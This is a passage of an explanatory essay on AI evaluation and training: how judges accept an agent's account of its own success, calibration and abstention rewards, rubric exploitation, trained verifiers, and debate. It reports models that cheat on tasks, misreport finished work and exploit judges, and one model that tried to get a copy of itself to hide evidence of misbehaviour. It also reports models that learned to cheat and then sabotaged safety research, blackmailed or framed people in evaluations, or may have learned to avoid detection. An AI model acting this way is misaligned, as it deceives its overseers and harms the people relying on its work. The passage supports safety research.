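For slop, a judge's most damaging weakness is accepting an account of success as proof of success. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. In one failed run, the agent repeatedly tried and failed to insert an image into a drawing, then successfully saved the file, which made the document look finished. In another, the judge gave more weight to the agent's description of its work than to the fact that a required command never appeared on the screen.

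Zhong and colleagues found something similar when they asked two Claude models to look for cheating in the records of their impossible tasks. The models detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating in the short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent in the larger SWE-bench tasks. One model accepted the excuse that a wrong result preserved compatibility with earlier versions, which Greenblatt had also seen in Opus 4.5's summary.

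Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared language models from 2026 with a separate group of cheaper judging models and found that both groups erred on largely the same questions, with a correlation of 0.95. A panel of such judges would mostly agree on the wrong answer to those questions. Agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge is sound either, since the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong answers.

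### What happens once developers use the score

An evaluation gets less informative as developers improve their models against it, even if they don't train on its tasks. If they try 50 training methods and keep the one with the fewest detected faults, they select partly for faults that the evaluation can't detect. METR warned in 2025 that improving models step by step against automatic tests could increase reward hacking without making the models more useful. An evaluation's scoring rule can also favour models that guess. FrontierMath does this by giving zero points for both a wrong answer and no answer. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing.

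METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes a more serious version of the problem. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and would probably catch worse behaviour too. If later models cheated much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says outsiders cannot settle the matter by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

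Developers can slow this process by keeping some tasks secret and leaving them out of routine decisions. But as models improve, any fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy to distinguish the best models. Evaluators can also use unsolved problems. Epoch AI has assembled 68 in mathematics, for which Lean can check any proof. No solutions exist to leak in advance, although the published proofs will enter later training data. The method also requires translating each problem correctly into Lean, and AI wrote 18 of the 68 translations.

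No tool can check an alignment plan the way Lean checks a formal proof. Yet Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that people can safely hand safety work over to AI systems only if those systems do well on confusing conceptual tasks, including ones whose results people cannot check effectively. It adds that poor evaluation could lead both people and AIs to work on the wrong things. As a partial substitute for such a tool, evaluators could plant an error in an alignment argument and see whether a model finds it, as Smyth and colleagues did with a mathematical proof. This would test a model's ability to review such arguments, but not to produce good ones.

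Better evaluations of code will probably do more for capabilities than for safety. Customers notice bad code, so companies have a strong commercial reason to measure it and train it away, while safety researchers benefit mainly because they also write a lot of code. Evaluations of conceptual work would favour safety more, since fewer customers pay for it and alignment depends on it. Measurements of the gap between claimed and actual success would also favour safety more, because a laboratory can use them to judge how far to trust a model's account of its own work, even if the model never improves.

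## Rewarding models for admitting doubt and failure

A model that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing avoids giving its user a false answer. Most benchmarks, and training rewards that count only correct answers, give no credit for this. Researchers have tried scoring rules under which a wrong answer scores lower than an admission of doubt. In some experiments these rules cut errors by more than half, though the models usually gave fewer correct answers too.

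### Why models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. The paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that pretraining produces them and that later training and evaluation cause them to persist.

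The argument about pretraining compares two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to sort statements into valid and false, given an even mix of true statements from the training distribution and false ones picked at random. Any language model can also do the sorting. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Then

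generation error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the training distribution and how often they appear in the model's output.

The proof adds up the sorting mistakes. The sorter accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of false statements it accepts is at most the total probability the model puts on them. It rejects a true statement if the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. If these rejected statements make up much of the training text, a calibrated model must also put a lot of probability on statements below the threshold. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must be on false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up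 half of the sorting test.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would make that change. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has 364 wrong dates. A model that has never seen someone's birthday cannot distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, so it will produce wrong dates.

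The share of facts that appear only once in the training data helps predict how often a pretrained model will get such facts wrong. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their share approximates the chance that the next birthday will be one it hasn't seen, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.

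The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it does not cover a model that repeats a popular misconception. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory counted as fact whatever the distribution of documents contained, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia.

The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would predict text poorly, but developers can change a model's behaviour after pretraining.

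### Putting a price on errors

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and zero by abstaining, so abstaining is never the better choice. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank an admission of doubt below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

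They propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60 per cent sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess is worth +0.6.

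Some exams for people already penalise wrong answers, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and older versions of the American SAT. The new element is announcing the threshold for each question. This allows the same model to do best at every threshold, provided that it accurately estimates its chance of being right and answers only when that chance exceeds the threshold. If the threshold were not announced, a cautious model would do better under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers could keep arguing about which penalty was right.

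Kalai and colleagues want this rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. Separate hallucination tests have had little influence, and a model that does well on them can still rank below its competitors on every other benchmark. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

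The 2025 paper proves that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks. Experiments that change the training reward give more direct evidence.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward was

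R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer given with 10 per cent confidence earns −0.01. The squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is 60 per cent sure expects 0.36 if it says so and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

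This reward gives the model no incentive to choose answers that are certainly wrong, even though it can be perfectly calibrated about them. If the model states its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Other scoring rules can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. If the penalty is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, a model with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

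The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so some questions lacked the necessary evidence. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent with an ordinary correctness reward and 62.1 per cent with the new reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 37 points with the ordinary reward to 3 with the new one. On mathematics problems, accuracy was again almost equal, and the gap fell from 26 points to 10.

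Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty narrowed the HotpotQA gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The loss of accuracy may not be small everywhere, though. In a comparison on programming tasks, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that this reward made models better calibrated but somewhat less accurate.

### Rewarding abstention

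A three-way reward trains the model to decide which of its answers to trust, whereas a stated confidence leaves that decision to the user. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to Kalai's rule with a threshold of 0.5.

Their training algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1, the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. Under the three-way reward, abstaining scores above average in such a group, so the model abstains more often on those questions. In groups with a correct answer, that answer scores highest, and abstentions became rarer during training.

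They trained two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The Llama model gave these results when it could read retrieved documents:

| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained with +1 or −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained with +1, 0 or −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

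The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai's argument implies. The three-way reward produced half as many errors as the two-way one, but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The loss of accuracy was sometimes larger. When Qwen answered four sets of questions from memory, its average error rate was 70.6 per cent with the two-way reward and 12.9 per cent with the three-way one, but its accuracy also fell, from 28.6 to 18.6 per cent.

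The training can also collapse, so that the model always takes a safe option or never does. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, c for falling back on a safe option and 0 for an error, so an attempt earns more on average than the safe option only if its chance of success exceeds c. They first trained a small network to solve mazes, where it could head for the goal or for a safe square that was easy to reach. With c at 0.4, two standard algorithms soon led it to choose the safe square every time, while with c at 0.1 it stopped using the safe square.

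Early in training the network rarely reached the goal, so the safe square paid better. Once it almost always went there, it had hardly any successes left to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore replaced the average reward with

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so rare successes get a large weight and pull the model back towards the task. TruthRL avoided the collapse with a reward equivalent to c = 0.5, which suggests the danger depends a lot on the model and task.

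They then applied the method to small language models and mathematics problems. Each problem came with instructions on how cautious to be, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses, much like an announced threshold. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that the model abstained on at least 73 per cent of the problems, but that is still a large improvement for a user who would otherwise have to check every answer.

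OpenAI's "confessions" method addresses cases that factual questions and competition problems do not cover, such as a model skipping half of a long task and saying it has finished. The model writes a separate report on what it did, and the reward for the report depends only on its honesty, so admitting a shortcut does not lower the score for the task itself. This might make models volunteer what Greenblatt's Opus 4.5 usually told him only when he asked. But a model cannot confess to a mistake it has not noticed, and the grader needs some way to establish what happened.

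### Error rates in late 2026

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge that penalises guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and put the total on a scale from −100 to 100. Only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13.

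A revised version followed in October 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with correct answers to 68 per cent of all the questions. The published figures also imply roughly how often Carbon and Fable were wrong, and how they would score with other penalties:

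| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Unanswered or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than the other model under ordinary grading but much lower when errors are penalized heavily. The last row is a slightly unfair test of both models, since either might have abstained more often if the instructions had announced the higher penalty.

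Leading models have improved a lot within a year. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57 per cent correct, but it scored only 20 because about 37 per cent of its answers were wrong. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so progress has probably been greater than the scores suggest. The benchmark measures finished models, not training methods, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding abstention.

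In *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October version, at 4 per cent. The rate can mislead on its own, because a model that never answers would score zero. In the September table, the lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

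### Too much doubt, or too little

Rewarding abstention too generously makes a model abstain on questions it could answer. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, errors on the CRAG benchmark fell by another 3.6 points, but correct answers fell by about 6 points.

A simpler method did far worse. It trained a model to imitate the answer "I don't know" on questions the model had failed in all of 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share the model solved fell from 83.0 per cent to 2.4 per cent, and it abstained on 91.3 per cent. It had apparently learned to say "I don't know" without learning to tell which questions it couldn't answer.

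The three-way reward transferred much better to GSM8K, where it raised accuracy slightly and reduced errors from 16.3 to 12.7 per cent. But the model abstained on less than a fifth of the problems it failed to solve, compared with more than half on CRAG.

Stated confidence has the same weakness. Damani and colleagues' model, whose confidence was off by 3 points on HotpotQA, was off by 21 points on six other sets of questions. It did much better than the ordinarily trained model, which was off by 46 points, but its confidence was still far too unreliable to act on. It also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

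Newer methods have not solved this. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, which improved calibration on two unfamiliar sets of questions but left visible errors. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of confidence in models' internal activations. The patterns it found carried over between similar datasets, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that confidence training can also leave most of a model's estimates at a few high values, so users learn little from them, and that a better starting point for the training spreads the estimates out.

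More capable models are not automatically better at abstaining when they should. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that performance on unanswerable questions did not improve steadily with model size, and that a 3-billion-parameter model with specific training could match or beat much larger models without it.

All of these methods fail when a model is confidently wrong. If it estimates that it has a 95 per cent chance of being right when the true chance is 40 per cent, it will answer whenever the confidence threshold is below 95 per cent. Training can correct these estimates on questions similar to the training questions, because penalties for wrong answers accumulate. On unfamiliar subjects the estimates go uncorrected, so catching the error requires citation checks or other outside evidence.

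Pressure to be helpful also works against abstention. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to concepts that do not exist, cites earlier findings that optimising models for helpfulness suppresses refusals even when a question has no answer. In the TruthRL experiments, a version of RLHF barely changed average error rates. Raters and customers may prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance, especially when they cannot tell that the answer is wrong, though these results don't test that directly. A company that loses customers to a rival with a more confident model has little reason to keep its own model cautious.

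### Effects on safety and capabilities

For safety, the most valuable admission would be that a model could not solve an alignment problem. A convincing false solution might be catastrophic, so the confidence threshold for answering should be very high. At t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points, and a model has to distinguish a 95 per cent chance of being right from a 99 per cent one. None of the experiments comes close to showing that precision on unfamiliar problems. A more modest benefit, realistic sooner, is that a laboratory could focus its limited human attention on the answers a model doubts, as long as it also samples some of the confident ones.

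The same methods make AI systems more useful commercially. A coding agent that hands difficult changes to a person needs less supervision on the rest. Calibrated confidence can also raise accuracy directly. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and weighted the answers by stated confidence, which was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. In the computer game Minesweeper, Arora and colleagues found that training a model to fall back also made it succeed more often. But most of the measured gain was in fewer errors, and accuracy usually stayed level or fell a little. These methods therefore probably add little to capabilities directly, though greater reliability would let companies deploy agents more widely.

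The question-answering experiments all relied on known answers, so a grader can't apply these rewards to a research plan until someone can tell whether the plan is right.

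## Training signals for work that is hard to grade

Research plans and proofs written in ordinary prose have no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge them. A training run can require hundreds of thousands of judgements, which usually come from another language model, and training amplifies that model's biases. Researchers have tried to get better judgements by dividing the work into parts, training the judge, or making models compete. Another approach is to train models on work that programs can check, in the hope that the improvements carry over to work that programs can't check.

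### Rewarding steps as well as answers

A model can reach the right number because two errors cancel out, and a reward for the final answer then reinforces both. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with this kind of reward still often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws.

One remedy is to grade each step. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark the steps of solutions to competition problems, and trained a reward model on the marks. It picked out correct solutions more often than one trained only on final answers. Step marks carry more information because they show where a solution goes wrong. If each step of a 20-step solution has a 98 per cent chance of being right, about a third of such solutions contain an error, and a wrong final answer doesn't show which step caused it.

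Marking every step is expensive, and it works best when each step is right or wrong by itself. A missing step gets no mark. In a research plan, whether a step is right may depend on an experiment nobody has run.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to one particular question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medicine and science. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a language model read a reference answer, wrote an average of seven or eight criteria, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then judged Qwen2.5-7B's responses. With 16 responses to each question, one pass through the medical questions meant grading about 320,000 responses.

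In one version, the judge decided separately whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was

R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The weight wⱼ is 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The correct dose is one of two essential criteria in its rubric, which also has three important criteria, one optional one and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3. A response that recommends twice the correct dose but meets every other criterion earns 4.3/5.3, or 81 per cent of the full reward. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, so it could penalise a dangerous error more heavily.

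Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
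| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped even without a reference answer, which matters for research problems that have none. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. On multiple-choice science questions, which are a more independent check, training with rubrics beat training with the judge's overall mark by up to 7 per cent in relative terms, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

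In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can gain from a judge's mistakes. They trained copies of a small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Three leading models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted but all three other models rejected.

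With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions, so by the end most of the newly credited progress was probably false. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The judges gave credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion, for claims they inferred but the response had never made, or for statements on roughly the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, with a similar mix of types.

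Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. When the three models used the rubric, they chose the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger judge over the original model's on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

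Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts that an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead. As training went on, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Their evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. Adding more criteria that penalise pitfalls may not be an easy fix. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent, perhaps because models are poor at predicting which mistakes to warn against.

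Newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Rubric Dropout randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model doesn't always train on the same list, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the original rubric.

Developers can also watch for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge is too generous by a constant amount, the two scores still move together. But if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

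Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that does not need a second judge. They showed the model the rubric, let it write responses, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. That likelihood should rise as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the likelihood stopped rising midway through training, at about the point where scores from the three stronger models peaked, although the training judge's scores kept going up. A developer could use this method to decide when to stop training, but it would miss the same problems the rubric misses.

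Rubrics are most useful when somebody knows roughly what a good answer contains. But for an unsolved alignment problem, possibly nobody knows enough to write the important criteria.

### Training a verifier to find faults in proofs

Mathematicians can find faults in a proof without having seen a correct one. Shao's team at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to do the same and then used it to train another model to write proofs. The system has three parts.

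1. **A verifier.** The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to read a proof, list its faults and predict the score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians' score.
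2. **A check on the verifier.** This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could earn full marks on a bad proof by inventing faults. Mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's reports as well, and the team trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's grade.
3. **A generator.** This model writes a proof and then reviews it in the verifier's format. The verifier scores the proof, and the same kind of check grades the review.

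The generator's reward, provided that it follows the required format, is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the quality of the review. If the review is otherwise perfect (m = 1), the possible rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator says 1 | Generator says 0.5 | Generator says 0 |
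|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A generator that cannot solve a problem gets the most reward by admitting it. The team added this part of the reward because the generator had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. But the penalty for overconfidence is mild. If a proof can only be complete or fatally flawed, the generator gets more reward on average by claiming success whenever the chance that the proof is complete is above 50 per cent.

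As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The verifier wrote many reports on each new proof, and repeated checks tested whether the faults they listed were real. If enough of the reports with the lowest score passed these checks, the proof received that score. If no report found a real fault, the proof received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

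Repeated reports, like a panel of judges, help most when their mistakes are independent. If a single report has a 10 per cent chance of catching a certain flaw, the chance that 64 independent reports all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 per cent. But if the verifier can't recognise that kind of flaw at all, 64 reports are no better than one, and the procedure will label the flawed proof correct and train the next verifier on that mistake.

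Checking the verifier raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The checking model itself graded the reports, which weakens this evidence. Human experts graded the final proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of computing power, keeping a pool of 64 proofs for each problem, generating 64 reports on each proof and running up to 16 rounds of revision.

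The generator's behaviour on the problems it failed to solve matters more for slop. It usually identified the real faults in its own proofs, which is what Demski had wanted from the models that gave him convincing but circular proofs. This suggests that training can produce accurate self-criticism even when no program can grade the work.

This was easier in mathematics, though, because experts mostly agree on whether a proof is valid and can point to the line where it fails. A plan for aligning a superintelligence could contain no faulty line and still fail because of something neither its author nor its reviewers thought of. Experts would also disagree about how to score such plans, so the first verifier would learn its trainers' opinions.

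### Provers, critics and debaters

Prover-verifier games train models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in 2024. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and a misleading prover earned reward for wrong ones that it accepted. The verifier then trained on both kinds and became harder to fool. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check in limited time, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

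The game needs an answer key to determine which prover to reward. Training on problems with known answers could still teach a model to write clearly in general. It is not yet known whether this would make flaws in a research plan easier to find or only make the plan more pleasant to read.

Critics have a smaller task than judges because they only have to point out possible faults for someone else to confirm. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued for this in an older talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People often miss bugs in a large program, but they can quickly check a reported bug if a model names the line and an input that makes the program fail. In an experiment he described, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques, although he called the effect subtle.

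A critic rewarded for every fault its reader accepts may learn to invent convincing ones, so DeepSeek trained a model to check its verifier's reports. Leike described a way to test critics without an answer key. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer, show people either the original or the altered version, and measure whether a critic helps them find the flaw. The same answers could also be used to train critics. An audience member objected that a model might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out.

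If people cannot judge a critic's bug report because the test case in it is too complicated, another model can look for faults in the test case. Leike hoped that several such layers of critique would let people supervise work far beyond their unaided ability, including alignment research, which he considered easier to evaluate than to produce. He worried that a model might learn which tasks its supervisors cannot evaluate and disregard their wishes on those tasks. He also doubted that people have a good way to evaluate economic policy, and research strategy may resemble economic policy more than debugging in this respect.

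In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge picks the winner, which earns the reward. An audience member at Leike's talk compared it to getting two physicists to argue about quantum gravity, a subject he did not fully understand. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so an honest debater should win if a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. But the refutation may be longer or more technical than the judge can follow. The debaters may also share a false assumption that neither has any reason to attack, and in Wentworth's scenario that assumption could be the fatal one.

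### Whether honest work carries over

When people can't judge a task, a developer can reward hard work and honest reporting on tasks that programs can check, and hope that the model behaves the same way on the task they can't judge. Redwood Research expects this to be easier with models only slightly more capable than safety work requires, because people can oversee more of what those models do.

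The best evidence that habits carry over from one kind of task to another comes from bad habits. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). Anthropic then gave them ordinary RLHF safety training, but the good behaviour carried over poorly from conversations to agentic work. The training stopped the misconduct in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests with agents (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

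Anthropic reduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct with inoculation prompting, in which developers add a training instruction that says cheating is acceptable on the task. The model still learns to cheat there, but because cheating no longer implies bad character, the model is less likely to misbehave in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method cut this broader misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

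Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat behaved worse in evaluations that included opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated on the programming problems, but behaved about as well in these evaluations as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny cite another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tried, so whether the method works may depend on the model or the wording.

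Changing the model's view of reward hacking beforehand did not have the same effect. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's statements about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change its behaviour.

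Inoculation may also hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When trained on its own answers, the model showed no wider misconduct under a harmless instruction or one with the opposite meaning, but under the original instruction, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. In another experiment, telling models never to adopt unexpected characters could bring out the character that inoculation had suppressed. Anthropic's reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable, because these models learned by imitating examples, and adding reasoning to the examples weakened the effect.

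In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated on nearly every task during training with an inoculation prompt, and almost stopped cheating when the researchers removed the prompt. Telling a model that a certain grader rewards only appearances might similarly keep it from polishing empty work elsewhere, but it would not teach the model to do good work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get more out of weak graders by labelling each training task with the kind of evaluation the work will receive, so that a model might learn how its behaviour should differ under stricter evaluation. The experiments are deliberately small and test whether such labels can steer behaviour at all.

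There is less evidence that good habits carry over. The rubric-trained models improved on multiple-choice questions, and the effects of rewarding abstention carried over partly to unfamiliar school mathematics, but conceptual research is much less like the training tasks than either of these. Experts could test this more directly with Jose and Stastny's models, by comparing research plans from those that learned to cheat with plans from those trained on the same problems after the researchers had closed the loopholes. With stronger models, this comparison would show whether honest practice on code improves work that no program can grade.

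### Likely effects on safety and capabilities

Trained verifiers are a clear case of dual-use research. DeepSeek's method made a model both much better at mathematics and more honest about its failures, and companies will want the same for law, medicine and engineering. Rubrics have similar commercial uses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that training on rubrics and verifiable rewards together worked better than training on either alone.

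Inoculation prompting helps safety more than capabilities, since it limits the damage from a bad reward without making the model more skilled. Models trained to critique alignment arguments, like evaluations of conceptual work, would also help safety more at first, although the techniques for training them would soon help with other kinds of work.

A training method that only partly works could make conceptual slop worse. If developers used a strong judge and the kind of rubric that Mahmoud and colleagues studied to train a model to write alignment plans, the plans would probably become longer and cover more of the expected topics, but contain more errors. Until experts can confirm that a judge scores sound plans above thorough-looking ones, using the judge to find faults is safer than using it as a reward.

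## Making a model's beliefs consistent with one another

A contradiction shows that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives a plan an 80 per cent chance of working and later gives it an 80 per cent chance of failing, a program can detect the mistake without knowing anything about the plan. Demski attributes slop to incoherence, in a broad sense that includes such contradictions, and wants researchers to make models more coherent.

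### Demski's diagnosis

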